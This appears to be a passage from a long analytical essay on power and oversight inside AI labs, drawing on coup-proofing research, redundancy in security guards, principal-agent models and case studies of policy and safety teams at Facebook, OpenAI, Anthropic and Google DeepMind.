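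The firms with more politics performed worse. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois thought politics took up executives' time and kept information from people who needed it. Eight firms are too few to establish this, and failure may also cause politics, since executives at a struggling company have more reason to protect themselves. Still, their finding that concentrated power leads to hidden manoeuvring plausibly applies to labs. It suggests that a chief executive who tells two executives different things about their jobs will hear less from both.

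### Rival armed forces

Rulers who fear their armies often build a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is the closest thing in government to a parallel team, because the new force does some of the army's work under a separate chain of command, often with better equipment.

In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes compiling data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She included rulers who had counterbalanced their militaries with rival forces and still lost power, whereas many earlier studies had looked mainly at cases where counterbalancing worked. She found that coups against rulers with rival forces were less likely to succeed.

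The reason seems to be that some soldiers resist. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which had failed, and found more evidence of resistance than of plotters struggling to coordinate several forces whose commanders seldom meet. Members of a presidential guard have a strong reason to fight for the old regime because they expect a new one to demote or disband them, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her book.

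However, rival forces don't deter soldiers from attempting coups. De Bruin's article *Preventing Coups d'état* reports that creating a new force increases the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. She thinks soldiers resent the newcomers. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she added that building rival forces can make a country's own military less effective. Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

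The kind of force may matter. New militias and intelligence services increased the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The case studies only partly fit these results. Militarised police served the rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba well, and a militia served Mali's ruler badly, but Ghana's new presidential guard did not keep Kwame Nkrumah in power.

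De Bruin admits that the claim about resentment is uncertain. Rulers may create a new force because they sense a coup coming, in which case the attempt might have happened anyway. Findings also differ between studies. *Coup proofing* reports that Powell (2012) found fewer coup attempts where there were paramilitary forces. It also describes a study by Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), which found that coups become less likely as a country approaches two equally strong forces, and more likely again beyond that point. A reviewer for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, had studied coups himself and was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent them. He wanted to see whether De Bruin's result on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing.

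### When extra guards reduce security

Two checks are not always safer than one, so a second safety team may not justify any resentment it causes. Sagan (2004) explained why in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which discusses guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many people wanted more of them. Engineers add backup pumps because one pump usually doesn't affect how well another works, but guards affect each other's performance.

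One danger of adding guards is that a new one may help thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, a site with 5 guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one disloyal guard, and a site with 20 has about an 18% chance. Sagan treats this as a kind of common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. Bodyguards have sometimes killed the people they were protecting, as two of Indira Gandhi's did in 1984.

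Guards may also shirk because they expect someone else to notice a problem. Suppose an evaluation team at Tarn catches 70% of serious flaws. A second, equally good team working independently would raise the total to 91%. But if each team relaxes and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, which is less than one careful team would catch alone.

Sagan called the remaining danger overcompensation. People who feel better protected take bigger risks, so a chief executive with two favourable reports might bring forward a release that he would have delayed with only one.

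*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of these mechanisms. Disloyal guards could make the system less secure as it grew, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because these results come from a simulation, they can show that the argument is consistent but not how often real guards behave this way.

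Experts disagreed about how widely Sagan's argument applies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought it applies to virtually any system in which someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. That would include evaluations at a lab. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred to start by assessing the risks.

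The point about insiders applies to labs because a parallel team with early access to a model gives more people the chance to steal its weights. Eight extra people add little risk at a company where hundreds already have access, but they add more if the lab has limited access to a very small group.

### How a second team affects the first

Aghion and Tirole's formula for real authority can be used to estimate how much influence an existing team loses to a parallel team. They did not analyse parallel teams, so the estimate is an inference from their formula.

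At Tarn, the existing team's real authority is (1 − E)e, where E is the chance that the chief executive finds an answer himself and e is the chance that the team does. A parallel team now gives him an answer with probability p, independently of the others. He is without one only if his own search and the new team both fail, so the existing team's real authority becomes:

(1 − E)(1 − p)e

With E = 0.2 and e = 0.6, the existing team starts with real authority of 0.48. Adding a parallel team with p = 0.5 halves this to 0.24, even though the existing team's formal rights stay the same.

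The team also has less reason to investigate. If it gains b from getting its way, the value of an extra unit of e falls from (1 − E)b to (1 − E)(1 − p)b. With b = 1 and the earlier example's cost of effort, (2/3)e², the team reduces e from 0.6 to 0.3. Its real authority is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, a quarter of what it was.

The chief executive may gain little from setting up the parallel team. Before he did so, there was a 68% chance that he or the existing team would find the answer. The new team would have raised this to 84% if the existing team had kept working as hard, but the existing team works less, so the chance rises only to 72%. With these numbers, a new team that has less than a one-in-three chance of finding the answer leaves the company slightly worse informed than before.

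The existing team reduces its effort even if it wants exactly what the chief executive wants, because its work changes nothing when he already has an answer. If he acts on whatever Oren tells him, the evaluation team loses the same amount of influence whether or not Oren is right.

Like the original model, this estimate works best where a release has to wait for an answer. Where releases go ahead by default, a second team that calls the model safe would probably weaken the evaluators too, but the formula doesn't show how much. It also leaves out pride, which would make some evaluators work harder to beat a rival.

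An executive could avoid much of the damage by refusing to decide until he has heard from both teams. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* supports a similar approach. In its model, when a decision-maker can't be sure how accurate two advisers are, the best rule makes the decision extremely sensitive to the information they jointly provide. Under such a rule, neither team can assume its work won't matter.

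### Staff who can leave

AI researchers can resign and join a rival lab, an option soldiers don't usually have with another country's army. This difference changes the predictions about loyalty more than those about information.

Suppose that, in the example of the ruler and his deputy, a deputy who joins a failed plot can get another job worth 40 to him, instead of getting nothing. The less able deputy now expects 60.4 from joining a plot (0.34 × 100 + 0.66 × 40), which is more than the 50 he gets for loyalty, so he joins every time. The able deputy still refuses weak plotters, because he expects only 46 from joining them. The ruler should therefore hire the able deputy, who is now less likely to betray him and is also the better worker.

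The original result holds again if the less able deputy's other prospects are worth less than about 24. The model therefore predicts that an insecure executive will look for someone who could not easily get as good a job elsewhere, or will make leaving expensive, perhaps with shares that take years to vest. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) also connects a ruler's choice of deputies to what those deputies could get without him. As long as rival labs want to hire nearly every competent researcher, executives should find it harder than dictators to secure loyalty by hiring mediocre people.

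De Bruin's findings are harder to apply to AI labs. She limits her argument to traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weak. A board that dismisses a chief executive is using a legal right, so a team that helps him resist may be protecting him from proper oversight. Her account of why guards fight could still apply, because people who owe their positions to one executive have a lot to lose if he goes. But OpenAI had nothing like a presidential guard when its staff brought Sam Altman back in 2023. Nearly all of them signed the letter calling for his return, so favouritism towards one team can't have been the main reason.

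Researchers probably resent a parallel team much as army officers resent a new guard, but they should respond differently. An officer may join a coup, whereas a researcher can look for another job. The executive therefore faces less open opposition than a dictator would and may conclude that the arrangement works, even as the lab loses the people who know most about its existing tests.

The arguments about advocates, shirking and real authority don't depend on whether people can leave, so they should apply to labs about as well as to other organisations. Being able to leave may even make the loss of effort worse, because people on a team that no longer influences decisions can spend their time looking for other jobs.

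### Predictions for AI labs

The table applies the research to a lab, and the row on departures replaces coup attempts with resignations.

| Condition | Predicted influence | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| The teams argue opposite sides, and the executive is undecided | Both teams have influence, depending on their evidence | Each team hides evidence against its own side, which is harmful if the other can't find it |
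| The new team builds something new, and senior managers make others share resources with it | The new team controls its own product and takes little influence from existing teams | The new team becomes isolated if other executives see it as a rival |
| The new team repeats existing work, and the executive listens to it first | The new team gains influence and the existing team loses it | The existing team investigates less, and the lab may end up knowing less |
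| The executive fears dismissal, and the new team's head has poor prospects elsewhere | The head has a lot of influence while the executive stays | The executive gets weaker advice |
| The existing staff resent the new team and can easily get other jobs | The new team's influence grows as they leave | The lab loses its most experienced evaluators |
| Both teams expect the other to catch mistakes | Two favourable reports carry more weight than they deserve | Both miss the same flaws, and the executive takes bigger risks |

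The prediction about departures is the easiest for outsiders to check, because researchers usually announce a new job. If it is right, more people should leave the existing team in the year after a parallel team appears than leave similar teams at other labs. De Bruin's difficulty with cause and effect applies here too, because an executive may set up a second team when the first is already losing people. If departures began to rise before the second team existed, that would suggest this explanation.

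## The position of policy staff

Researchers have some bargaining power even on a team that executives ignore, because rival labs want to hire them. Policy staff probably have less, and how much they have depends on which of three teams they work on. The usage policy team restricts products, the policy research team produces findings that may embarrass the company, and the government affairs team defends the company's interests.

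### Whom each group needs

Usage-policy staff depend on the product organisation to enforce their rules. At Tarn, the invented lab, they can write a rule against using the chatbot to impersonate officials, but the rule does little until engineers build a filter for it, and those engineers take their priorities from the head of product. Rules also turn away some customers, so policy staff keep asking for help from people whose sales the rules reduce.

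Policy researchers depend on their company for data and for permission to publish. For example, a study of how Tarn's customers replace workers with its model requires usage records that only Tarn has, and Tarn must approve the paper before the researchers can publish it. Most of the researchers' readers are outside the company. This helps the researchers find other jobs, but it also means that the company can launch products without waiting for their work.

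Government-affairs staff need the chief executive's confidence, because officials have little use for a lobbyist who can't speak for the company. These staff have few natural opponents inside the company. If they get a bill softened, for example, the product team has fewer requirements to meet.

Suppose one executive at Tarn runs both usage policy and government affairs. A governor whose approval Tarn needs for a data centre wants his campaign exempted from one of the usage rules. The usage-policy staff object, while the government-affairs staff want to grant the exemption. If the two teams had separate heads, the dispute would probably go to the chief executive, who would hear both sides. Because she runs both teams, the executive can settle it herself, and the chief executive may never learn that anyone objected.

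She also has a reason to favour the governor, because an approved data centre is easier to point to than a harm that a rule prevented. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a job combines an easily measured task with one that is hard to measure, rewarding success at the first draws effort away from the second. One of their remedies is to put the two tasks in different jobs.

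### Facebook's policy department

Facebook, now Meta, is the best-documented case of one executive overseeing both functions. Joel Kaplan, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, ran its global public policy, and the staff who wrote the rules on hate speech and other content worked in his organisation.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2020 that Kaplan had also led the vetting of product changes meant to make the site less divisive. One proposal would have reduced the reach of posts favoured by extremely active users. Kaplan objected that it could hurt harmless enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookie sale. Mark Zuckerberg heard both sides and approved the change at a fifth of its proposed strength. Kaplan told the newspaper that he had approved some of the other changes and had been trying to bring discipline and rigour to the process.

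That defence has some merit, because somebody should check for side effects before a company changes what billions of people see. But the same person didn't have to be responsible for the company's relations with politicians.

The second case came from India. In August 2020 the Journal reported that Facebook employees had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a politician from the governing party, should lose his account over anti-Muslim posts. Ankhi Das, the company's top public-policy executive in India, opposed this and told staff that punishing the party's politicians would damage Facebook's business there. A spokesman confirmed that she had raised concerns about the political fallout, but denied that they were the only factor in the decision. Ajit Mohan, who ran Facebook in India, wrote that no single person made such decisions and that several teams contributed to them. Facebook banned Singh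 about three weeks after the article appeared.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, argued that the company's core problem was having one policy organisation both set the platform's rules and keep governments happy. He thought this biased decisions towards the powerful. Mohan's reply doesn't really answer him, because the team responsible for pleasing the government can have the most influence even when several teams contribute to a decision.

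However, separate departments might not have changed the decision about very active users, since Zuckerberg heard the opposing view and still sided mostly with Kaplan. Separation should matter more for decisions that never reach the chief executive, which presumably include many disputes over a single account.

Meta did not adopt Stamos's idea. In January 2025 Kaplan became head of global affairs. That month he presented the company's decision to end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its hate speech rules, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office.

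### OpenAI's AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and distributing its staff among other teams. The economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, whom OpenAI (2024) had just named its first chief economist.

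Brundage complained mainly about limits on publishing. According to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, he wrote in a farewell post that these "have become too much." In the same post, he accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and said he had helped write OpenAI's own rules. He also wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, which is easier from outside. OpenAI had offered to support that work, but he worried that accepting could compromise his independence.

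His account is more credible because it is mild. He describes having less freedom than he wanted as a senior policy researcher, but he doesn't identify any finding that OpenAI suppressed. The public record also doesn't show that his team changed any decision about a model. The team's work was split up and continued, but no single group still had the job of telling the leadership that it wasn't ready.

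### The dispute over economic research

The economic researchers had their own dispute a year later. Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises accounts from Wired's sources. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of the team had left. Unnamed insiders thought the company had become more reluctant to publish on job losses and other economic harms, and preferred to publish good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

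Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He added that because the company also puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes." A manager could use this principle to ask for proposed solutions alongside a worrying result, or to hold back the result until a solution exists, which may never happen.

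OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesperson told Wired that it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. The expansion may well be real, but a team can publish more papers on fewer subjects. Dated internal drafts, and the reasons for rejecting them, would be much better evidence for either side.

In its defence, OpenAI credited Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, with pushing to hire Chatterji, Lapowsky reports. Lehane, whose main job is to advance OpenAI's interests with governments, therefore had a say in who would lead research that governments might use against the company. OpenAI filed the announcement of Chatterji's appointment under "Global Affairs," but this doesn't establish that Chatterji reports to Lehane. If Cunningham was right, the team had moved from informing decisions towards explaining them afterwards.

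Other labs have hired economists. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) lists Anton Korinek at Anthropic and Alex Imas at Google DeepMind, and puts total pay for senior researchers at AI labs at up to $925,000 a year. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, said he hoped the companies didn't want economists only to promote their views.

One partial remedy is for a lab to support research by people who don't work there. In OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, selected outsiders pursue their own projects with support from the company's economists. The outsiders have less to fear from OpenAI's managers than employees do. But they still need the company's help, and those who hope to take part again may avoid the questions it would least welcome.

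### The dismissal of the head of product policy

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was in charge of the company's usage rules. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed it. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Futurism and TechSpot.

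OpenAI and Beiermeister disagree about why she left. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague and said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised" at the company. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false." Both accounts became public through the same newspaper, and nobody has published the findings of an investigation. The timing gives some reason to suspect retaliation, but someone who objects to a product can also face an unrelated complaint, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

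As head of product policy, she had little authority. Altman had announced the product publicly, so unless he was willing to reverse himself, her team could at most influence its safeguards. Her objection had not stopped the plan by the time she left. Whatever the real reason for her dismissal, her successor may hesitate to oppose something the chief executive has promised.

### Anthropic's separate heads

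Anthropic split research and government affairs into separate jobs in March 2026. Jack Clark, who had led the company's policy work, took over the new Anthropic Institute, and Sarah Heck took over Public Policy. The Institute absorbed the Frontier Red Team, the Societal Impacts team and the economic researchers.

Clark's position protects the Institute better than a reporting line would. He shares in the co-founders' voting control, so an executive who disliked the Institute's findings would find it very hard to sideline him. But he also has a lot of money in the company, and the Institute's researchers depend on him much as OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on Ilya Sutskever.

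Anthropic talks about the dangers of AI far more freely than OpenAI does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much of white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it frightens people to get rules that suit it. Whether or not he is right, a gloomy paper about jobs doesn't embarrass Anthropic, because it agrees with what Amodei already says. A finding that Claude is less useful than advertised, or that one of Anthropic's favoured regulations does no good, would be a proper test of the Institute's freedom, but no such case has become public.

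In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove usage limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance from its contract, and Anthropic refused. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk," which Anthropic challenged in court. A government-affairs department that cared only about customer relations would have advised giving in. But Amodei himself supported the limits, so the case doesn't show that usage-policy staff could have defended them without him.

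### Turner's proposal at Google DeepMind

Google accepted a deal of the kind that Anthropic had refused. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to prevent it, and described his attempt in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that would rule out some uses, such as autonomous targeting without human control, but allow others, such as missile defence.

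He also proposed a seven-member review body, which Google's chief scientist would appoint. Google Cloud, which sells the contracts, would have two seats. The body would advise the chief scientist and Google's chief executive privately and could delay a contract by at most ten days, but could not veto it. The executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose each time they did.

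On 1 April 2026 Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner writes that they didn't answer his first message. After he reminded them, one sent him to some of their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that a response would take months. He went back to the two senior people, pointed out that the Pentagon had set a deadline in early July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They read the message and didn't reply. News of the deal came on 27 April.

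Fortune independently confirms the deal and reports that more than 600 employees signed a letter against it. Turner is the only source for the unanswered messages. He was campaigning against the deal, though he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. He also reports that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. This weakens his case because it suggests Google had a process that could change some decisions.

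Policy staff are the gatekeepers in Turner's account. Hassabis didn't have to reject the proposal, because sending it to two busy senior people was enough to keep it out of the negotiations. He may have sincerely wanted their opinion. They may also have had no part in the Pentagon deal, in which case Google bypassed them as well as Turner. The account can't settle this, but either way, nobody with authority had to give a reason for saying no.

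According to Turner, Hassabis told employees that Google's principles had not changed. Turner objects that the company removed its explicit bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing under pressure, and preferred to take part in the decisions himself. He has a point, since OpenAI's board lost its conflict with Sam Altman in 2023. But Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure and, unlike the body Turner proposes, doesn't have to disclose anything.

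### How OpenAI's global affairs group grew

People often expect government-affairs staff to gain power as regulation approaches, because a company then has more to lose from a badly written law. OpenAI's history mostly fits this expectation. Anna Makanju led its policy work before Lehane, and in May 2023 she sat behind Altman as he proposed to the Senate that the government license large language models. Lehane had a reputation for much rougher politics, and had helped the crypto industry defeat candidates it disliked.

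By August 2024 Lehane had replaced Makanju as head of global policy. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI had moved her involuntarily to a less prominent role, and OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The same month, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. OpenAI opposed the bill and says it had done so before Lehane took over. Some of its staff signed an open letter supporting the bill. Kwon had told employees they could sign, but the company's position didn't change. The governor vetoed the bill.

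The timing supports the expectation about regulation, but Altman may have promoted Lehane because he trusted him, and might have done so without any bill. Lehane had advised Altman during the board crisis of November 2023, before joining the company.

In 2026, OpenAI employees were unhappy about the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. They also disliked its links to Leading the Future, a political group that spends money against candidates who favour strict AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given the group $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees pressed Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. Around the same time, it stopped supporting the liability bill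 and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger Illinois bill that requires audits.

This is the best sign so far that technical staff at a lab can change its lobbying, though the order of events doesn't prove the cause. OpenAI also had a strategic reason to back SB 315. Lehane wants large states to pass similar laws that together work as a national standard, which he calls "reverse federalism," and SB 315 suits that plan. The staff's success was also incomplete. An operative at an affiliate of Leading the Future told Transformer that OpenAI was one of its funders, while OpenAI and the group both denied that the company had given it any money. (Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded one of OpenAI's critics. Transformer discloses this.)

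The group continued to grow in September, when OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) linked the hires to intensifying efforts to regulate AI. Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI* reported that they came from both parties and that one is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, would advise it on national security and help its teams understand what security agencies need. The same day, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a memo in which Lehane compared supporting a ban on new data centres to voting for the Iraq war.

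New hires show that OpenAI thinks this work is worth paying for. They are weaker evidence of power inside the company, since most departments at a fast-growing lab get bigger. Driscoll's role may be more important than the state jobs, because it gives security agencies a direct way to convey what they want to the people who build the products.

### Whether regulation helps internal experts

There is a good argument that regulation shifts influence from government affairs staff to internal experts once a law takes effect. After a law passes, the company has to write safety frameworks and explain test results to auditors. Lobbyists can't do this work, because it requires understanding both the models and the rules. Strategic contingencies theory suggests that the experts who can do it should gain influence, since they solve an urgent problem for the company.

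In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a frequent critic of the industry, became head of a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. He told Axios that he would work on frontier AI policy and on the company's internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* reports that he answers to Kwon and that his subjects include catastrophic risk and labour market disruption.

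Ball's remit therefore overlaps with the work of the economists and perhaps of Lehane's group, but there is no evidence that he has the personal trust or preferred access that would make his a parallel team. It is unclear which side of the argument he supports. A lab might want him for his knowledge of governance, to help it comply with laws, or for his experience as the main author of the US government's AI Action Plan, to help it influence them. There is no public account so far of his team changing a decision about a model.

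California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a first test of the argument. OpenAI has published the framework that the law requires, but it also dismissed its head of product policy that January and placed its safety staff under a research executive in July. Neither event had much to do with SB 53, but they don't suggest that the need to comply has protected internal experts.

This may be because SB 53 requires documents, and lawyers can do much of the work of writing them. European privacy law goes further by requiring many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, or add other duties that conflict with it. That last rule would have made it hard for Facebook to put one person in charge of both its content rules and its lobbying. SB 53 protects employees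 who report serious dangers, but it creates no comparable post.

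## Safety structures without substance

A company that has to publish a safety framework can write a good one and carry on working as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, a gap between a formal structure and what the organisation does, or between what it does and the result it intended. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in a 1977 article about why so many organisations have departments and procedures that don't seem to help them work better. They argued that outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have these things and reward it with trust and money. But following every such procedure would get in the way of the work, so managers keep the structure and let the work go on without it.

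*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses schools to illustrate the idea. A principal can announce a new teaching policy, but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that most people think only of policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires. Bromley and Powell considered means–ends decoupling, in which the organisation follows its policy but this does little for the policy's purpose, to be more common and more important.

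Suppose Tarn, the invented lab, has a rule that evaluators must get each new model four weeks before release. If they usually get it three days before, and nobody keeps track, Tarn's practice doesn't match its policy. Tarn could also follow the rule exactly and still learn very little, if the evaluators spent their four weeks asking the model multiple-choice questions about biology when the real danger is that it could talk an amateur through laboratory work.

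Both gaps have appeared at real labs. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power that the team reportedly never received. Anthropic carried out its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview as planned, but the review missed the most concerning behaviour.

Laws and audits should reduce policy–practice decoupling, because an auditor can check whether Tarn's evaluators got the model on time. They may do much less about means–ends decoupling, because preventing AI disasters is among the hardest results to measure. Ali and colleagues summarise Bromley and Powell as arguing that organisations comply with their own policies when demands for transparency make it embarrassing to ignore them. Where results are hard to measure, however, nobody can tell whether complying achieves anything.

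A gap of either kind doesn't prove that executives are cynical. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies, found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps were intentional, and others emerged without anyone planning them. At Tarn, the evaluators might get the model late because an executive wants it that way, or because the engineer who used to send it to them changed jobs.

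### Diversity programmes at 708 workplaces

Critics have long suspected companies of setting up diversity programmes for show too, but the results of those programmes can be counted. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, counted them at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They took the race and sex of managers from employers' annual reports to the federal government, and interviewed someone at each workplace, usually a personnel manager, about when it had started and stopped each of seven programmes.

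Three of the programmes made somebody responsible for results: affirmative action plans with yearly goals, diversity committees, and full-time diversity staff. Diversity training and grading managers on diversity were meant to reduce bias, and networking and mentoring to reduce isolation. Kalev and her co-authors compared each workplace with itself over time, adjusting for changes in factors such as its size and experience of lawsuits.

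The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group, for the three responsibility programmes and for training.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

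The gains are smaller than they look because some groups held very few management jobs to begin with. At the average workplace that set up a committee, black women's share of management jobs rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and white women's rose from 23% to about 26%.

Diversity training worked better when somebody was responsible for results. For white women, its effect was significantly better at workplaces that also had a plan, a committee or diversity staff. The differences for black women and black men were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Employers still used training more than most of the measures that worked better. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered it to managers, while 19% had a diversity committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff.

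Kalev and colleagues explain the pattern with Max Weber's idea that executives who want to reach a specialised goal should appoint specialists to pursue it. A shared goal that is nobody's main job tends to be neglected when line managers are struggling to meet production and financial targets. Labs have the same choice. They can train all their researchers in safety and publish their principles, or they can give one person the job of tracking a particular danger and reporting on it. The study suggests that the training will do little unless someone has that job.

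The analogy fails when safety work becomes expensive, because a head of safety may have to hold up the company's most valuable product, while a diversity manager can succeed without ever stopping one. Employers could also check the makeup of their management every year to see whether a diversity programme was working, but a lab that avoids a catastrophe can't tell whether its safety staff prevented it.

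Like the research on bank risk officers, the study can't rule out that a new chief executive brought about both the committee and the promotions. Kalev and her co-authors recorded whether a committee existed but not what it could decide, so their results support assigning responsibility but provide little evidence about how much authority should come with it.

They also cite an earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors, which found that hardly any employer reached its own hiring goals, but that the goals still had a positive effect. Similarly, OpenAI's broken promise may have gotten the Superalignment team more chips than it would otherwise have received, though the team complained, with good reason, of getting far too few.

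### Staff who carry the risk themselves

When a company makes nobody responsible for the fairness and accountability of its AI systems, the work falls to the employees who care most about it. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations. One recalled that the standard response to a new concern was "Whose job is this?" Fourteen of the 26 worked on it alone, and 11 did it in their own time on top of their official jobs.

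Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press. Some interviewees had learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models about to be deployed. The volunteers sometimes risked their careers, and many had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews.

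Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. The staff usually found product teams friendly and willing to help in principle. But they lacked support from executives, who seldom gave them the authority to require changes before a launch, so they had to persuade people one at a time. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

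Influence of this kind is easily lost. An intern had three bosses in three months, and staff who had spent a long time winning over a product manager could lose the relationship in a reorganisation. Relying on such influence also puts the risk on the person who speaks up. A man whom Ali and her co-authors call Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that he would be the one to see any problem that came up near a launch, and would in effect have to be the whistleblower, with no protection. The product team could have blamed him for the delay if he spoke up, but staying quiet would have made him the employee who knew about the problem and said nothing. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups bore more of this pressure.

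A formal process takes some of the burden off individuals. A few of the people Ali and her co-authors interviewed worked at companies where every product had an early impact assessment and a committee reviewed the sensitive ones. They usually liked this arrangement because it could catch problems that might otherwise be missed while many colleagues were still learning to spot them. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted to go further and give many people, from individual employees to board members, a veto that nobody could overrule. No major lab is known to have anything like this. Executives could reasonably object that a single mistaken employee could permanently stop a useful product.

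These studies can't establish how common the problems are. Many interviewees in both were found through referrals. Ali and her co-authors contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk, but the most frightened ones probably declined, so the bias could go either way. Most of the interviewees worked on fairness at large companies before frontier labs had big safety teams. A safety researcher whom rival labs want to hire risks less by speaking up than Dave did.

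### OpenAI's Mission Alignment team

On 25 September 2024, Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team at OpenAI. He wrote that Achiam would work across the company to get its parts, including its culture, right so that the mission could succeed. In February 2026 Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, reported that OpenAI had recently disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist.

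OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, a spokesperson said that the team's members had moved to different roles doing similar work, but didn't disclose the roles. OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand its mission and the effects of AI. Data Phoenix thought the team's job had also included keeping OpenAI's own operations consistent with the mission.

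The two descriptions lead to different conclusions about the closure. If the team only explained the mission, OpenAI lost no check on its decisions by closing it, though the team's name had suggested a larger role. If the team was supposed to check the company's conduct, somebody else should now be doing that, and OpenAI hasn't named anyone. Altman's 2024 announcement was closer to the second description. OpenAI gave the first when it was explaining why closing the team didn't matter much.

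There is no public sign that Mission Alignment ever delayed a launch or had the right to, and seven people could not have checked much at a company with thousands of employees. It therefore seems more likely that the team never had much authority than that OpenAI dismantled a working check. If so, the team's purpose has exceeded its authority since OpenAI assigned it that purpose in 2024.

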